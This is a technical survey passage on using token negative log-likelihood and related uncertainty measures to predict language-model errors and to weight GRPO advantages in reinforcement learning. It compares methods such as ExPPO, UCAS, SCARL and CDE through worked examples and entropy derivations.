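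Their experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, each before and after instruction tuning. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Averaged over all conditions, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.721. The best of five sampling methods, with ten answers per question, reached 0.707. This was a version of semantic entropy that ignores the answers' probabilities and only counts how many fall into each group. The averages by type of answer were:

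| Answers and grading | G-NLL | Semantic entropy by counting |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, graded by a language model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, graded by a language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

Changing how the same short answers are graded moves the AUROC by about 0.1, far more than the gap between the two methods. Extra words lower an answer's word-overlap score against a short reference and also raise its summed NLL, so part of the higher AUROC under word-overlap grading may reflect this shared sensitivity to length. With full-sentence answers, which can be phrased in more ways, G-NLL did better than counting for only three of the six models.

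G-NLL depends on greedy decoding. Aichberger and colleagues also scored randomly sampled responses on TriviaQA, and the summed NLL of these responses predicted errors clearly less well than the summed NLL of the greedy response. Beam search, which uses more compute to look for the most likely response, did slightly better than greedy decoding. The responses in a GRPO group are sampled randomly, so the results for greedy responses probably overstate how well the NLL predicts errors when it is used in training.

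### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes before the next-token probabilities. It could in principle pick up signs of an error that the probabilities don't show. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They planted a wrong intermediate result, such as a number off by one or ten times too large, in the text the model had to continue, and carried the error through the later steps. They then trained linear probes on five model variants of 3 to 8 billion parameters to tell these texts from texts without the error.

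The probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every variant. Goel and colleagues then tested whether the same probes could predict when a planted error would spoil a final answer that the model had got right from the clean text. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. A signal that detects a mistake in the context very well can therefore fail to predict whether the mistake will change the answer. Mean NLL had an AUROC of 0.417 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.411 for Llama 3.1 8B, so spoiled answers tended to have slightly lower NLLs than the others. This is weak evidence that the relation is inverted, because the models solved less than a third of the clean problems and few answers could go from right to wrong.

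The reader that Shi and colleagues built did much better because they trained it to predict wrong answers, which is what the AUROC measures. They used 512 questions, each labelled with whether the model's final answer was wrong. The reader's inputs include the mean and maximum token NLL and a 64-number summary of the hidden state, so its lead is not due to the activations alone. They also tested a probe trained to predict semantic entropy rather than errors. Its AUROCs of 0.690, 0.788 and 0.670 are about the same as those of the mean NLL.

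A good probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Shi and colleagues add that the probe may need refitting when the underlying model changes. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, so a probe would need regular refitting during training, whereas the NLL always comes from the model that wrote the response.

### Decisive tokens, length and style

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. The two completed sentences differ in one token, and their summed NLLs differ by 0.69. Averaged over six tokens, the difference is 0.12. If the sentence is part of a 500-token response, the difference in mean NLL falls to 0.0014, and ordinary variation in phrasing would easily change the mean by more than that.

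Zhu and colleagues found that a few tokens can provide most of the useful signal. They scored every token in an answer and averaged only the highest scores. Averaging the top three to ten worked well for conversational questions about a passage, and the top one to five for questions about news articles, even though the answers were about 20 tokens long. For questions about medical records, the best number was between 20 and 50, close to the whole answer. They scored tokens by the size of the positive logits rather than by NLL, which keeps information that probabilities lose. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities, and hence the same NLL, as logits of 12, 11 and 10. With Qwen3.5-4B on the news questions, this score reached 0.751 from a single answer, close to the 0.761 of semantic entropy.

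Hoche and colleagues weighted each token by how much it influenced their encoder's comparison of answers. This raised the average AUROC of token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678, and its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.669 to 0.769. But on HotpotQA the AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699, so down-weighting tokens that seem unimportant can also remove useful information.

Dilution also makes the score depend on style. The single word "Canberra" at a probability of 0.6 has a mean NLL of 0.51. In the full sentence, with each of the first five words at 0.98, the mean falls to 0.10, although "Canberra" still has a probability of 0.6.

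Length alone also has some predictive value. In the tests by Villani and colleagues, the number of tokens in an answer had a median AUROC of 0.562, and in 11 of the 80 tests it was the best of seven measures computed from a single response. A correlation between NLL and errors can therefore come partly from length.

### Wording, ambiguity and ignorance

A model can spread its probability over several responses for quite different reasons. Consider three questions for which it gives each of four responses a probability of 0.25:

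- Asked for the capital of France, it has four ways of saying "Paris". The uncertainty is only about wording.
- Asked for a prime number below ten, it answers 2, 3, 5 or 7. All four are correct, and the uncertainty is inherent in the question.
- Asked when a little-known composer was born, it gives one of four years. At most one is correct, and the model lacks the knowledge to choose.

Every response has a summed NLL of 1.39, although the error rate is zero for the first two questions and at least 75% for the composer. Dividing by length does not help, because the result still does not show why the other responses were possible. Semantic entropy identifies the uncertainty about wording, since all four answers about France form one group with an entropy of zero. However, it is 1.39 for both the prime numbers and the composer, so it does not distinguish between those two questions.

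Ignorance can also leave the model's probabilities concentrated on one answer. Aichberger and colleagues describe this by imagining all the other parameter settings $\tilde\theta$ that the training data would support, weighted by how plausible the data make them. With the logarithmic rule, the total uncertainty is

$$\underbrace{H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{spread of this model's responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{disagreement with other plausible models}}$$

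where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The entropy term covers wording, ambiguity and any ignorance that makes the model spread its probability. The divergence term covers ignorance that the model's own distribution hides.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" at a probability of 0.95. Half of the other plausible models assign "yes" the same probability, and half assign it only 0.05. The first model's entropy is 0.20, and the expected divergence between it and the other models is 1.32, so disagreement between models accounts for 87% of the total uncertainty. The NLL of a response from the first model can only estimate the entropy. Measuring the disagreement would require other models, such as the ensembles that Malinin and Gales trained.

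### Confident errors

Even an ensemble fails if the training data are consistently wrong. Suppose Sydney appears as the capital of Australia so often in the data that any model trained on them gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. The NLL of the wrong answer is then only 0.05, and the models' predictions agree. Sampling hardly helps either, because there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all be "Sydney", which makes the estimated semantic entropy zero. Better grouping, such as with the encoder of Hoche and colleagues, doesn't solve the problem, because identical wrong answers belong in the same group. Villani and colleagues state more generally that if the token entropies of wrong answers have the same distribution as those of right ones, no test based on token entropies can tell wrong answers from right ones.

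Shi and colleagues' results suggest that confident errors are common. When they discarded the 30% of answers with the highest mean NLL, 24% of the remaining answers were still wrong for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, 32% for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 29% for Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA. Filtering by semantic entropy instead left 19%, 30% and 26% wrong, and filtering with the reader trained on labelled errors left 17%, 27% and 25%. Treating 70% of answers as confident is generous, and a stricter cut-off might leave fewer errors.

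Asking models about their confidence did not reveal the hidden errors. When Goel and colleagues asked for a numerical rating, the models gave almost only extreme values, and error rates did not differ detectably between the two ends of the scale. Villani and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to an affirmative reply as the confidence score. This score did worse than perplexity on all eight datasets, with an AUROC of 0.454 on TriviaQA.

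### Ranking answers to different questions

All of these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so a measure can get a high AUROC by tracking how hard the questions are. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict their logit-based score from the prompt alone. On the news questions with Qwen3.5-4B, the predicted score had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.751 for the score computed from the complete answer. Most of the score's ability to predict errors was therefore available from the question.

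In a GRPO group, all responses answer the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't help NLL predict which responses are wrong. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly four times, with a mean NLL of 0.1 each time. It answers a hard question correctly twice and incorrectly twice, with a mean NLL of 0.3 each time. Across all eight responses, the AUROC is 0.83, because the easy question supplies four confident correct answers. Within the hard question, it is 0.5, because the right and wrong responses have the same mean NLL.

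The answers in these studies were short, which is another reason for caution. Villani and colleagues capped them at 128 or 256 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues' answers averaged between 9 and 43. A reasoning response can run to thousands of tokens, most of them working rather than the answer, so dilution and variation in wording can both have much larger effects.

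## Standardising uncertainty within a group and weighting the advantage

All the responses in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so a trainer can compare their mean token NLLs and use the comparison to adjust their advantages. Once the verifier has scored the group and GRPO has computed the advantages $A_i$, the general recipe has five steps:

1. Average the stored negative log-probabilities of each response to get its mean token NLL, $\bar u_i$.
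2. Standardise these values within the group: $z_i=\big(\bar u_i-\mathrm{mean}(\bar u)\big)/\mathrm{std}(\bar u)$.
3. Map each $z_i$ to a positive weight $w_i$ that equals 1 when $z_i=0$.
4. Multiply the advantage by the weight: $\tilde A_i=w_iA_i$.
5. Run the usual clipped update with $\tilde A_i$, treating $w_i$ as a constant so that no gradient flows through it.

A positive $z_i$ means that the model was less certain of response $i$ than it was, on average, of its other attempts at the same problem. The last step matters because without it, gradients would flow through the weight. If the weight rises with uncertainty, training could then increase a correct response's weighted advantage by making its tokens less probable, when it should make them more probable.

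### One group worked through

Suppose four responses have mean NLLs of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and the verifier accepts the first and the last. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.187. A common choice of weight depends on the outcome:

$$w_i=\begin{cases}\exp(\lambda z_i) & \text{if } A_i>0\\ \exp(-\lambda z_i) & \text{if } A_i<0\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$ it gives:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
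|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token NLL | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| $z$ | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Weighted advantage | +0.81 | −1.11 | −1.00 | +1.38 |

The uncertain success now gets 1.7 times as much weight as the confident one, and the more confident of the two errors gets the larger penalty. A negative $\lambda$ would do the reverse and favour confident successes.

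An outcome-blind weight uses $\exp(0.2z)$ for every response, right or wrong. The two successes keep their values of +0.81 and +1.38, but the second response gets −0.90 instead of −1.11, so the model receives a smaller penalty for an error because it was confident. Outcome-blind weighting amplifies learning from uncertain responses, whether they are right or wrong.

Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026), in *SCARL*, tested whether the distinction matters by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with their outcome-conditioned weight and with a version that ignored the outcome. Average Pass@32 over five mathematics benchmarks was 57.1 with the outcome-conditioned weight, 56.6 with the outcome-blind one and 56.4 with no weight. The order fits their argument, but a half-point difference is weak evidence. Changing the full method's one setting moved the result between 54.7 and 57.1.

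### The closest published methods

Several methods resemble the recipe closely. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, use the same measure of uncertainty. Their method, ExPPO, standardises the mean token NLL within each group and passes $z$ through the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The adjusted advantage is

$$\hat A_i=A_i+\lambda\,|A_i|\,g_i\tanh z_i .$$

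The gate $g_i$ depends on $q$, the fraction of correct responses in the group. It equals $1-q$ for responses with above-average NLL (uncertain) and $q$ for those with below-average NLL (confident). If one of 16 responses is correct, uncertain responses have a gate of 0.94 and confident ones 0.06, so the adjustment acts almost entirely on the uncertain responses. If 15 of 16 are correct, it acts almost entirely on the confident ones, reducing the reward for those that are correct and increasing the penalty for any that are wrong.

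ExPPO then multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor, so that their absolute values sum to the original total. In the example group, where $q=0.5$, setting $\lambda=0.4$ gives advantages of +0.82, −1.06, −0.97 and +1.15. The advantage of the uncertain success increases less than under the exponential weight because the hyperbolic tangent reduces its $z$ from 1.60 to 0.92.

UCAS, introduced in *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025), uses the same standardisation and outcome-conditioned exponential, but measures confidence by how far the next-token distributions are from uniform. The paper also motivates the exponential by showing that, of all the weights that shift a group's average by a fixed amount towards responses whose confidence disagrees with their outcome, the most even (those with maximum entropy) are exponential in $z$.

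They tried three strengths on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 80.0% at 0.1, 80.4% at 0.2 and 78.8% at 0.4. They attribute the drop at 0.4 to strong weights overshadowing the correctness signal. In the worked group, a strength of 0.4 would make the update from the uncertain success 2.9 times that from the confident one. The explanation is plausible, but the drop is only eight problems.

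UMAD may be the most closely related method. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, designed it for models that debate mathematics problems with one another. It uses the mean token NLL as a practical proxy for uncertainty when shaping the advantage, and is motivated by UCAS.

Other methods apply similar ideas to single tokens or actions. *EP-GRPO* (2026) standardises token entropy by group statistics and passes it through a gate. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) skips the standardisation and scales each update by a gate that depends on the product of the advantage and the action's NLL. An unlikely action with a positive advantage gets a larger update. An action that already has high probability under the policy has an NLL near zero, so its gate is near one half.

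### Multiplying the advantage or adding to it

ExPPO's formula looks like an additive bonus, but it is also a multiplication, because $\hat A_i=A_i\big(1+\lambda g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\tanh z_i\big)$. The same translation works approximately for the exponential weight. For small $\lambda z$, $\exp(\lambda z)$ is close to $1+\lambda z$, so the outcome-conditioned weight gives

$$w_iA_i\approx A_i+\lambda\,|A_i|\,z_i$$

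for correct and incorrect responses alike. Multiplying by an outcome-conditioned weight is therefore nearly the same as adding a bonus that ignores the outcome. In the worked group, the additive version gives +0.79, −1.11, −1.00 and +1.32, close to the multiplied values.

The two forms agree because of the factor $|A_i|$. Without it, an additive bonus can reverse the sign of the advantage. In a group of 64 with a single success, each failure has an advantage of −0.126. Adding $0.2z$ to a failure with $z=1$ gives +0.074, so training makes a wrong answer more likely. A positive multiplier cannot change the sign. Ke and colleagues list several additive methods, including CDE, that need a cap, a clip or a bounded coefficient to prevent this reversal.

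*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer et al., 2026) uses a compromise to train a model on open scientific problems. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement within a small ensemble, standardises it within the group, scales it by the group's mean absolute advantage, and adds it to the advantage. This keeps the bonus in proportion to the reward signal but does not guarantee that the advantage keeps its sign. In the group of 64, the mean absolute advantage is 0.248, so with a coefficient of 0.2 a failure would still be reinforced if its $z$ exceeded about 2.5. That may be acceptable in a search for one outstanding solution, where a novel failure can help find it, but it is harder to justify for problems with a single right answer.

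### What standardising cancels

If a prompt uses unusual notation that adds 0.5 to the mean NLL of every response, the worked group becomes 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.20, but the $z$ values do not change. They also stay the same if another model's NLLs are all twice as large. Standardising therefore removes any offset that comes from the prompt and any common scale that comes from the model.

Without standardisation, a weight such as $\exp(0.2\bar u)$ would multiply every advantage on the unusual prompt by an extra factor of 1.11, so the method would partly weight prompts by difficulty. The strength $\lambda$ would also need retuning. Ke and colleagues say that the spread of response log-likelihoods varies by orders of magnitude across models and stages of training. They divide by that spread, which lets them use one setting throughout their experiments.

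The same cancellation discards information about how uncertain the model was overall, so a group in which it was nearly certain of everything and one in which it was guessing can have identical $z$ values. To treat those prompts differently, a method has to measure uncertainty for the prompt as a whole, as *SEED-GRPO* (2025) does.

### Where standardising goes wrong

Standardising can give tiny differences in NLL the same effect on the weights as large ones. The NLLs 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.305 have exactly the same $z$ values as the worked group, so they receive the same weights. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.001 in the mean is a difference of 1 in the summed NLL, which a single unusual word can produce. The problem is likely to get worse as a policy loses entropy, because the differences shrink but standardising still stretches them to the same size.

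Most implementations guard against division by zero but not against the inflated scores that a small, nonzero spread can produce. ExPPO replaces a very small standard deviation with a tiny constant, and Riaz and colleagues set the scores to zero only if the spread is exactly zero. A larger constant would help. With 0.05 added to the standard deviation, the last response in the nearly uniform group has a $z$ of 0.06 and a weight of 1.01, while the corresponding response in the original group still has a $z$ of 1.27. However, the constant then has to suit the scale of the model's uncertainty values, which loses some of the benefit of standardising.

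In a small group, a response's $z$ depends heavily on which other responses were sampled. The third response in the worked example has a $z$ of 0. If the fourth had an NLL of 0.30 instead of 0.70, the third would have a $z$ of 1.41, and the weight on its penalty would drop from 1.00 to 0.75, even though the response itself was unchanged. In a group of two, the $z$ values are always −1 and +1 unless the NLLs are equal, so they don't reflect the size of the gap between the NLLs.

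In a group of size $G$, no $z$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. The limit is 1.73 for a group of four and 7.9 for a group of 64. In the larger group, an exponential weight with $\lambda=0.2$ could reach 4.9. Riaz and colleagues clip $z$ at ±3, which would limit this weight to 1.82. They show that clipping has no effect in groups of ten or fewer, and their experiments used groups of eight.

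In small groups, one outlier can also shrink the differences among the other responses' $z$ values. If the fourth response had an NLL of 7.0, its $z$ would rise only from 1.60 to 1.73, but the other three would move from −1.07, −0.53 and 0 to −0.61, −0.58 and −0.54, leaving them nearly equal. Clipping does not restore these differences because it comes after the division by the standard deviation. Trimming the NLLs before standardising, or using ranks, would work better.

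If all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. Multiplying by an uncertainty weight leaves them at zero, so the group still contributes nothing to the policy gradient. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size and $p$ is the probability that each response is correct. For a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight have equal rewards.

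An additive bonus could act on unanimous groups, but it would depend only on the model's own uncertainty, so in a group of failures it would reinforce the more uncertain wrong answers. The scaling that Riaz and colleagues use removes the bonus whenever all the advantages are zero. EP-GRPO does train on unanimous groups, through a separate term that takes its sign from the reward.

### The weight as a learning rate for each response

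At the first gradient step after sampling, before the clip has any effect, the update is proportional to

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_iA_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The weight multiplies the step the model takes on response $i$, so Ke and colleagues describe it as a learning rate for each sequence. A weight of 1.38 has the same effect as raising the learning rate by 38% for that response alone.

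The weight is positive, so it factors out of the minimum in GRPO's objective and leaves the clipping limits unchanged. A heavily weighted response reaches its limit sooner but can't go past it. Weighting may therefore lose some of its effect when the trainer makes many updates per batch instead of one.

A response's length can affect its influence on the update more than its uncertainty weight does. Some GRPO variants average the loss over all tokens in the batch instead of first averaging within each response. A 2,000-token response then has four times the total influence of a 500-token response with the same advantage, whereas the weights in the worked group differ by a factor of 1.7.

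*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a convenient form of the update for rewards of 0 and 1. Write $s_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards. The unweighted GRPO update is exactly

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_is_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, times $\sigma$. Putting weights into the same sum gives

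$$\frac1G\sum_i w_iA_is_i=\sigma\,(\bar w_+\tilde s_+-\bar w_-\tilde s_-).$$

Here $\bar w_+$ and $\bar w_-$ are the average weights of the correct and incorrect responses, and $\tilde s_+$ and $\tilde s_-$ are the weighted averages of their gradients. The weights change how much each response contributes to its class's average gradient and how much each class counts. In the worked group, the uncertain correct response gets 63% of the weight in $\tilde s_+$ instead of 50%. The average weight is 1.09 for correct responses and 1.06 for incorrect ones, so the correct class counts slightly more.

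Weighting also changes the total size of the update. In the worked group, the absolute advantages add up to 4 before weighting and 4.30 after. The total after weighting would have been 3.43 if the two most confident responses had been the correct ones, and 4.73 if they had been the wrong ones. Unless this is corrected, the recipe makes the model learn less from prompts where its confidence agrees with the verifier and more from prompts where it does not.

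ExPPO removes this effect by rescaling the group, but the balance between successes and failures can still shift. SCARL instead divides each weight by the average weight of its class. For the worked group, that would give +0.74, −1.05, −0.95 and +1.26, and each class would keep its total of 2.

Weighting can change the gradient even when it keeps the totals fixed. The responses have different gradients, so moving weight from one to another changes the direction of their sum. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves the corresponding result for tokens, where positive weights that average one preserve the sign and total of the advantage but generally change the expected policy gradient.

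### Why the baseline no longer cancels

A baseline $b$ drops out of the expected gradient only if it is the same for every response. Once a weight $w(y)$ multiplies it, it contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,w(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y w(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline, which used to affect only the noise, now affects what the model learns.

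A model with three possible responses shows how much. It gives a common success a probability of 0.6, a rare success 0.1 and a failure 0.3, and the weights are 0.8, 1.4 and 1.0. Treating each response as a single choice with its own logit, the expected push on each logit is its probability times the difference between its weighted advantage and the average weighted advantage:

| | Common success | Rare success | Failure |
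|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, any baseline | +0.180 | +0.030 | −0.210 |
| Weighted, baseline 0.7 | +0.158 | +0.044 | −0.203 |
| Weighted, baseline 0 | +0.108 | +0.078 | −0.186 |

The baseline of 0.7 is the model's accuracy on the prompt, which GRPO's group mean estimates. The same weights increase the push on the rare success by about half with this baseline and more than double it with a baseline of zero. Two trainers that use the same weighting formula with different baselines therefore optimise different objectives, and results from one do not transfer directly to the other.

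### When a bonus is an entropy bonus

Adding the summed NLL to the advantage has a simple interpretation. Let $S(y)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and let $H$ be the entropy of the response distribution. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\nabla H=-\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+1\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[S(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities sum to a constant. A policy-gradient trainer computes the right-hand side if it adds $S(y)$ to each advantage and treats $S(y)$ as a fixed number. An additive bonus of $\beta S$, with no clipping or standardising, therefore has the same expected gradient as adding $\beta H$ to the training objective.

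With the mean NLL in place of the sum, the identity no longer holds exactly. If $T$ is the length of the response, the expected gradient of the bonus becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{S}{T}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{S}{T}\Big]+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\Big].$$

The bonus encourages a higher mean NLL and, through the last term, shorter responses. For a response of 1,000 tokens, $1/T$ is 0.001, which is negligible compared with a mean NLL of 0.3. The last term matters only if the model can stop after a few tokens.

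Standardising makes the bonus's strength vary from prompt to prompt. The approximate bonus $\lambda|A_i|z_i$ equals the NLL's deviation from the group mean multiplied by $\lambda|A_i|/\mathrm{std}(\bar u)$. That factor is 1.07 in the worked group and 107 in the nearly uniform one, so the bonus encourages uncertainty most strongly, per unit of NLL, where the responses differ least in NLL.

Raising entropy is not the same as finding more correct solutions. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup separate the entropy of the responses into three parts:

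$$H=H(\text{outcome})+p\,H(\text{response}\mid\text{correct})+(1-p)\,H(\text{response}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

In their example, two models each solve a problem half the time, and each has two correct and two incorrect kinds of response. The first gives its correct kinds probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and its incorrect kinds 0.25 each. The second gives its correct kinds 0.25 each and its incorrect kinds 0.49 and 0.01. The two models have the same total entropy, but in ten samples the first has about a 10% chance of producing its rarer correct kind, while the second has a 94% chance of producing any given correct kind.

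Their experiments fit this distinction. They trained three models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters with plain GRPO, GRPO plus an entropy bonus, and ExPPO. The entropy bonus kept entropy high but gave low Pass@k on the mathematics benchmarks. ExPPO finished with the highest Pass@k for all three models, on mathematics and on four tests from other fields. However, the 7-billion-parameter model without this training remained competitive at the largest numbers of samples.

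### The covariance of log-probability and advantage

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the rule that explains most of these entropy effects. In the form given by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Extreme Tokens*, the change in entropy after a step of size $\eta$ is

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_\theta,\,A\big).$$

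If probable outputs tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The rule assumes a natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the distribution rather than in the parameters.

For whole responses, the derivation is short. Such a step multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A(y)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To first order, the probability of response $y$ changes by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(A(y)-\mathbb{E}[A])$. Substituting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

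$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\sum_y\pi(y)\,\big(A(y)-\mathbb{E}[A]\big)\log\pi(y)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,A).$$

Zhang and colleagues derived how a single sampled token affects entropy under the ordinary gradient. In the three-token distribution used earlier, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, reinforcing the most likely token with an advantage of 1 lowers the entropy by $0.14\eta$. Reinforcing either of the others raises it by $0.28\eta$. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, these changes average to zero. Entropy therefore changes on average only if the advantages differ systematically between likely and unlikely tokens. *STARE* (2026) also finds that the entropy change equals the advantage times a function of the token's probability.

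Replacing $A$ with $wA$ changes the covariance. A group in which confidence and correctness agree shows the effect best. Keep the four NLLs from before, but let the first two responses be correct and the last two wrong. Using the mean NLL as a stand-in for $-\log\pi$, the predicted rates of entropy change are:

| Weight | Weighted advantages | Rate of entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.150 |
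| Outcome-conditioned | +0.81, +0.90, −1.00, −0.73 | −0.117 |
| Outcome-blind | +0.81, +0.90, −1.00, −1.38 | −0.166 |

The outcome-conditioned weight slows the loss of entropy by about a fifth, while the outcome-blind one speeds it up, because it adds to the penalty on the uncertain failure. The difference follows from the approximate forms of the two weights. The outcome-conditioned weight adds $\lambda|A_i|z_i$ to each advantage, and the covariance of this term with the NLL is

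$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(\bar u)}{G}\sum_i|A_i|\,z_i^2,$$

which can't be negative. The outcome-blind weight has $A_i$ in place of $|A_i|$, so its contribution can have either sign.

This guarantee applies to the mean NLL, whereas the entropy of whole responses depends on the summed NLL. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup prove a similar result for ExPPO and draw the same distinction. Suppose one correct response has 200 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.40 and another has 1,000 tokens with a mean of 0.20. Under the recipe, the short response counts as more uncertain and gets the larger advantage. But its summed NLL is 80, compared with 200 for the long one, so the model was far more likely to write it, and favouring it lowers the entropy of the response distribution.

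By the same calculation, the expected reward, and so accuracy, changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r,wA)$. Positive weights keep the advantages of correct responses positive and those of incorrect responses negative, so this covariance is positive and accuracy still rises, to first order. An additive bonus that flips the signs of advantages does not guarantee this increase.

Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup consider the expected number of different correct solutions in $K$ samples. For $K=8$, a small increase in the probability of a solution that has a 1% chance adds about 100 times as much to this number as the same increase for one with a 49% chance. ExPPO helps find additional correct solutions if the correct responses with high NLLs are the rare solutions. However, a common solution in unusual wording also has a high NLL, and the weight doesn't distinguish it from a rare solution.

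Weighting whole responses also controls the covariance only coarsely. Wang and colleagues tracked the covariance over 50 training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated it. To reduce the influence of those tokens, they weight each token by $\exp(-c^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the token's contribution to the covariance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the contributions, and then rescale the weights to average one.

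After 200 steps, their version scored 86.4% on MATH-500, while plain GRPO had dropped from 85.0% at step 100 to 79.8%. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 2.7 points, but 2.0 of those came from solving four more problems on a 40-problem test, so the stability over training is the more convincing result.

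## Methods that learn more from uncertain successes and confident errors

Most published methods that weight advantages by uncertainty give extra weight to correct responses that the model was unlikely to write and to wrong responses that it was confident in. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways, and writes the common solution 40% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time. With eight responses per group, the rare solution appears in about one group in thirteen. GRPO gives both solutions the same advantage when they appear together, but the common one appears forty times as often, so it gets most of the reinforcement. Because probabilities must add up to 1, raising the common solution's probability tends to lower the rare one's, and the rare solution may disappear before the model samples it again.

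A similar argument applies to errors. A wrong answer that the model gives 30% of the time lowers its accuracy on that problem by 30 percentage points, whereas one it gives 0.1% of the time has almost no effect, and penalising the rare error mainly makes the model's answers less varied.

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model has mastered this already: smaller update | Rare success: larger update |
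| Wrong | Entrenched mistake: larger penalty | Exploratory mistake: smaller penalty |

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, sort responses in this way, and describe confident errors as overfitting and uncertain successes as effective exploration.

An unlikely success can be a lucky guess rather than the good solution this argument assumes. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) exclude correct responses from training if the base model gives them a perplexity above 2.5, because they are probably lucky guesses. They also exclude wrong responses with a base-model perplexity below 1.05, which they take to be nearly correct reasoning with a small slip. Their method, CAPO, otherwise gives more weight to uncertain successes and confident errors, so it departs from the argument only at the extremes. When they trained without these exclusions,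 entropy climbed and accuracy stalled or fell.

### Adding uncertainty to the reward or the advantage

An older way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning is to count how often the learner has visited each situation and give a bonus reward for rare ones. Dai and colleagues first tried this approach by converting each response into a vector, sorting the vectors into cells and counting how many fell in each. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were no use for distinguishing one line of reasoning from another.

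They then used the model's own probabilities. CDE (Curiosity-Driven Exploration) adds a bonus to the reward of each response before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+\omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r_i|}{\kappa},\ \alpha\,\bar u_i\Big)$$

They call this a perplexity bonus, but $\bar u_i$ is the mean token NLL. The reward is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. With $\kappa=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the bonus can't exceed a third of the reward's magnitude, so a wrong response's total is always negative. Because of this cap, all responses with a mean NLL above 0.33 receive the same bonus. The weight $\omega_t$ falls during training.

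Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus has the intended effect in a simplified setting, where the update maximises the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. This update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta\tilde r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two correct responses have the same $r$ and the same rescaling, so the changes in their log-probabilities differ only by $\eta$ times the difference in their bonuses. The less certain one therefore gains more, unless both have reached the cap. By the same reasoning, the more confident of two wrong responses loses more.

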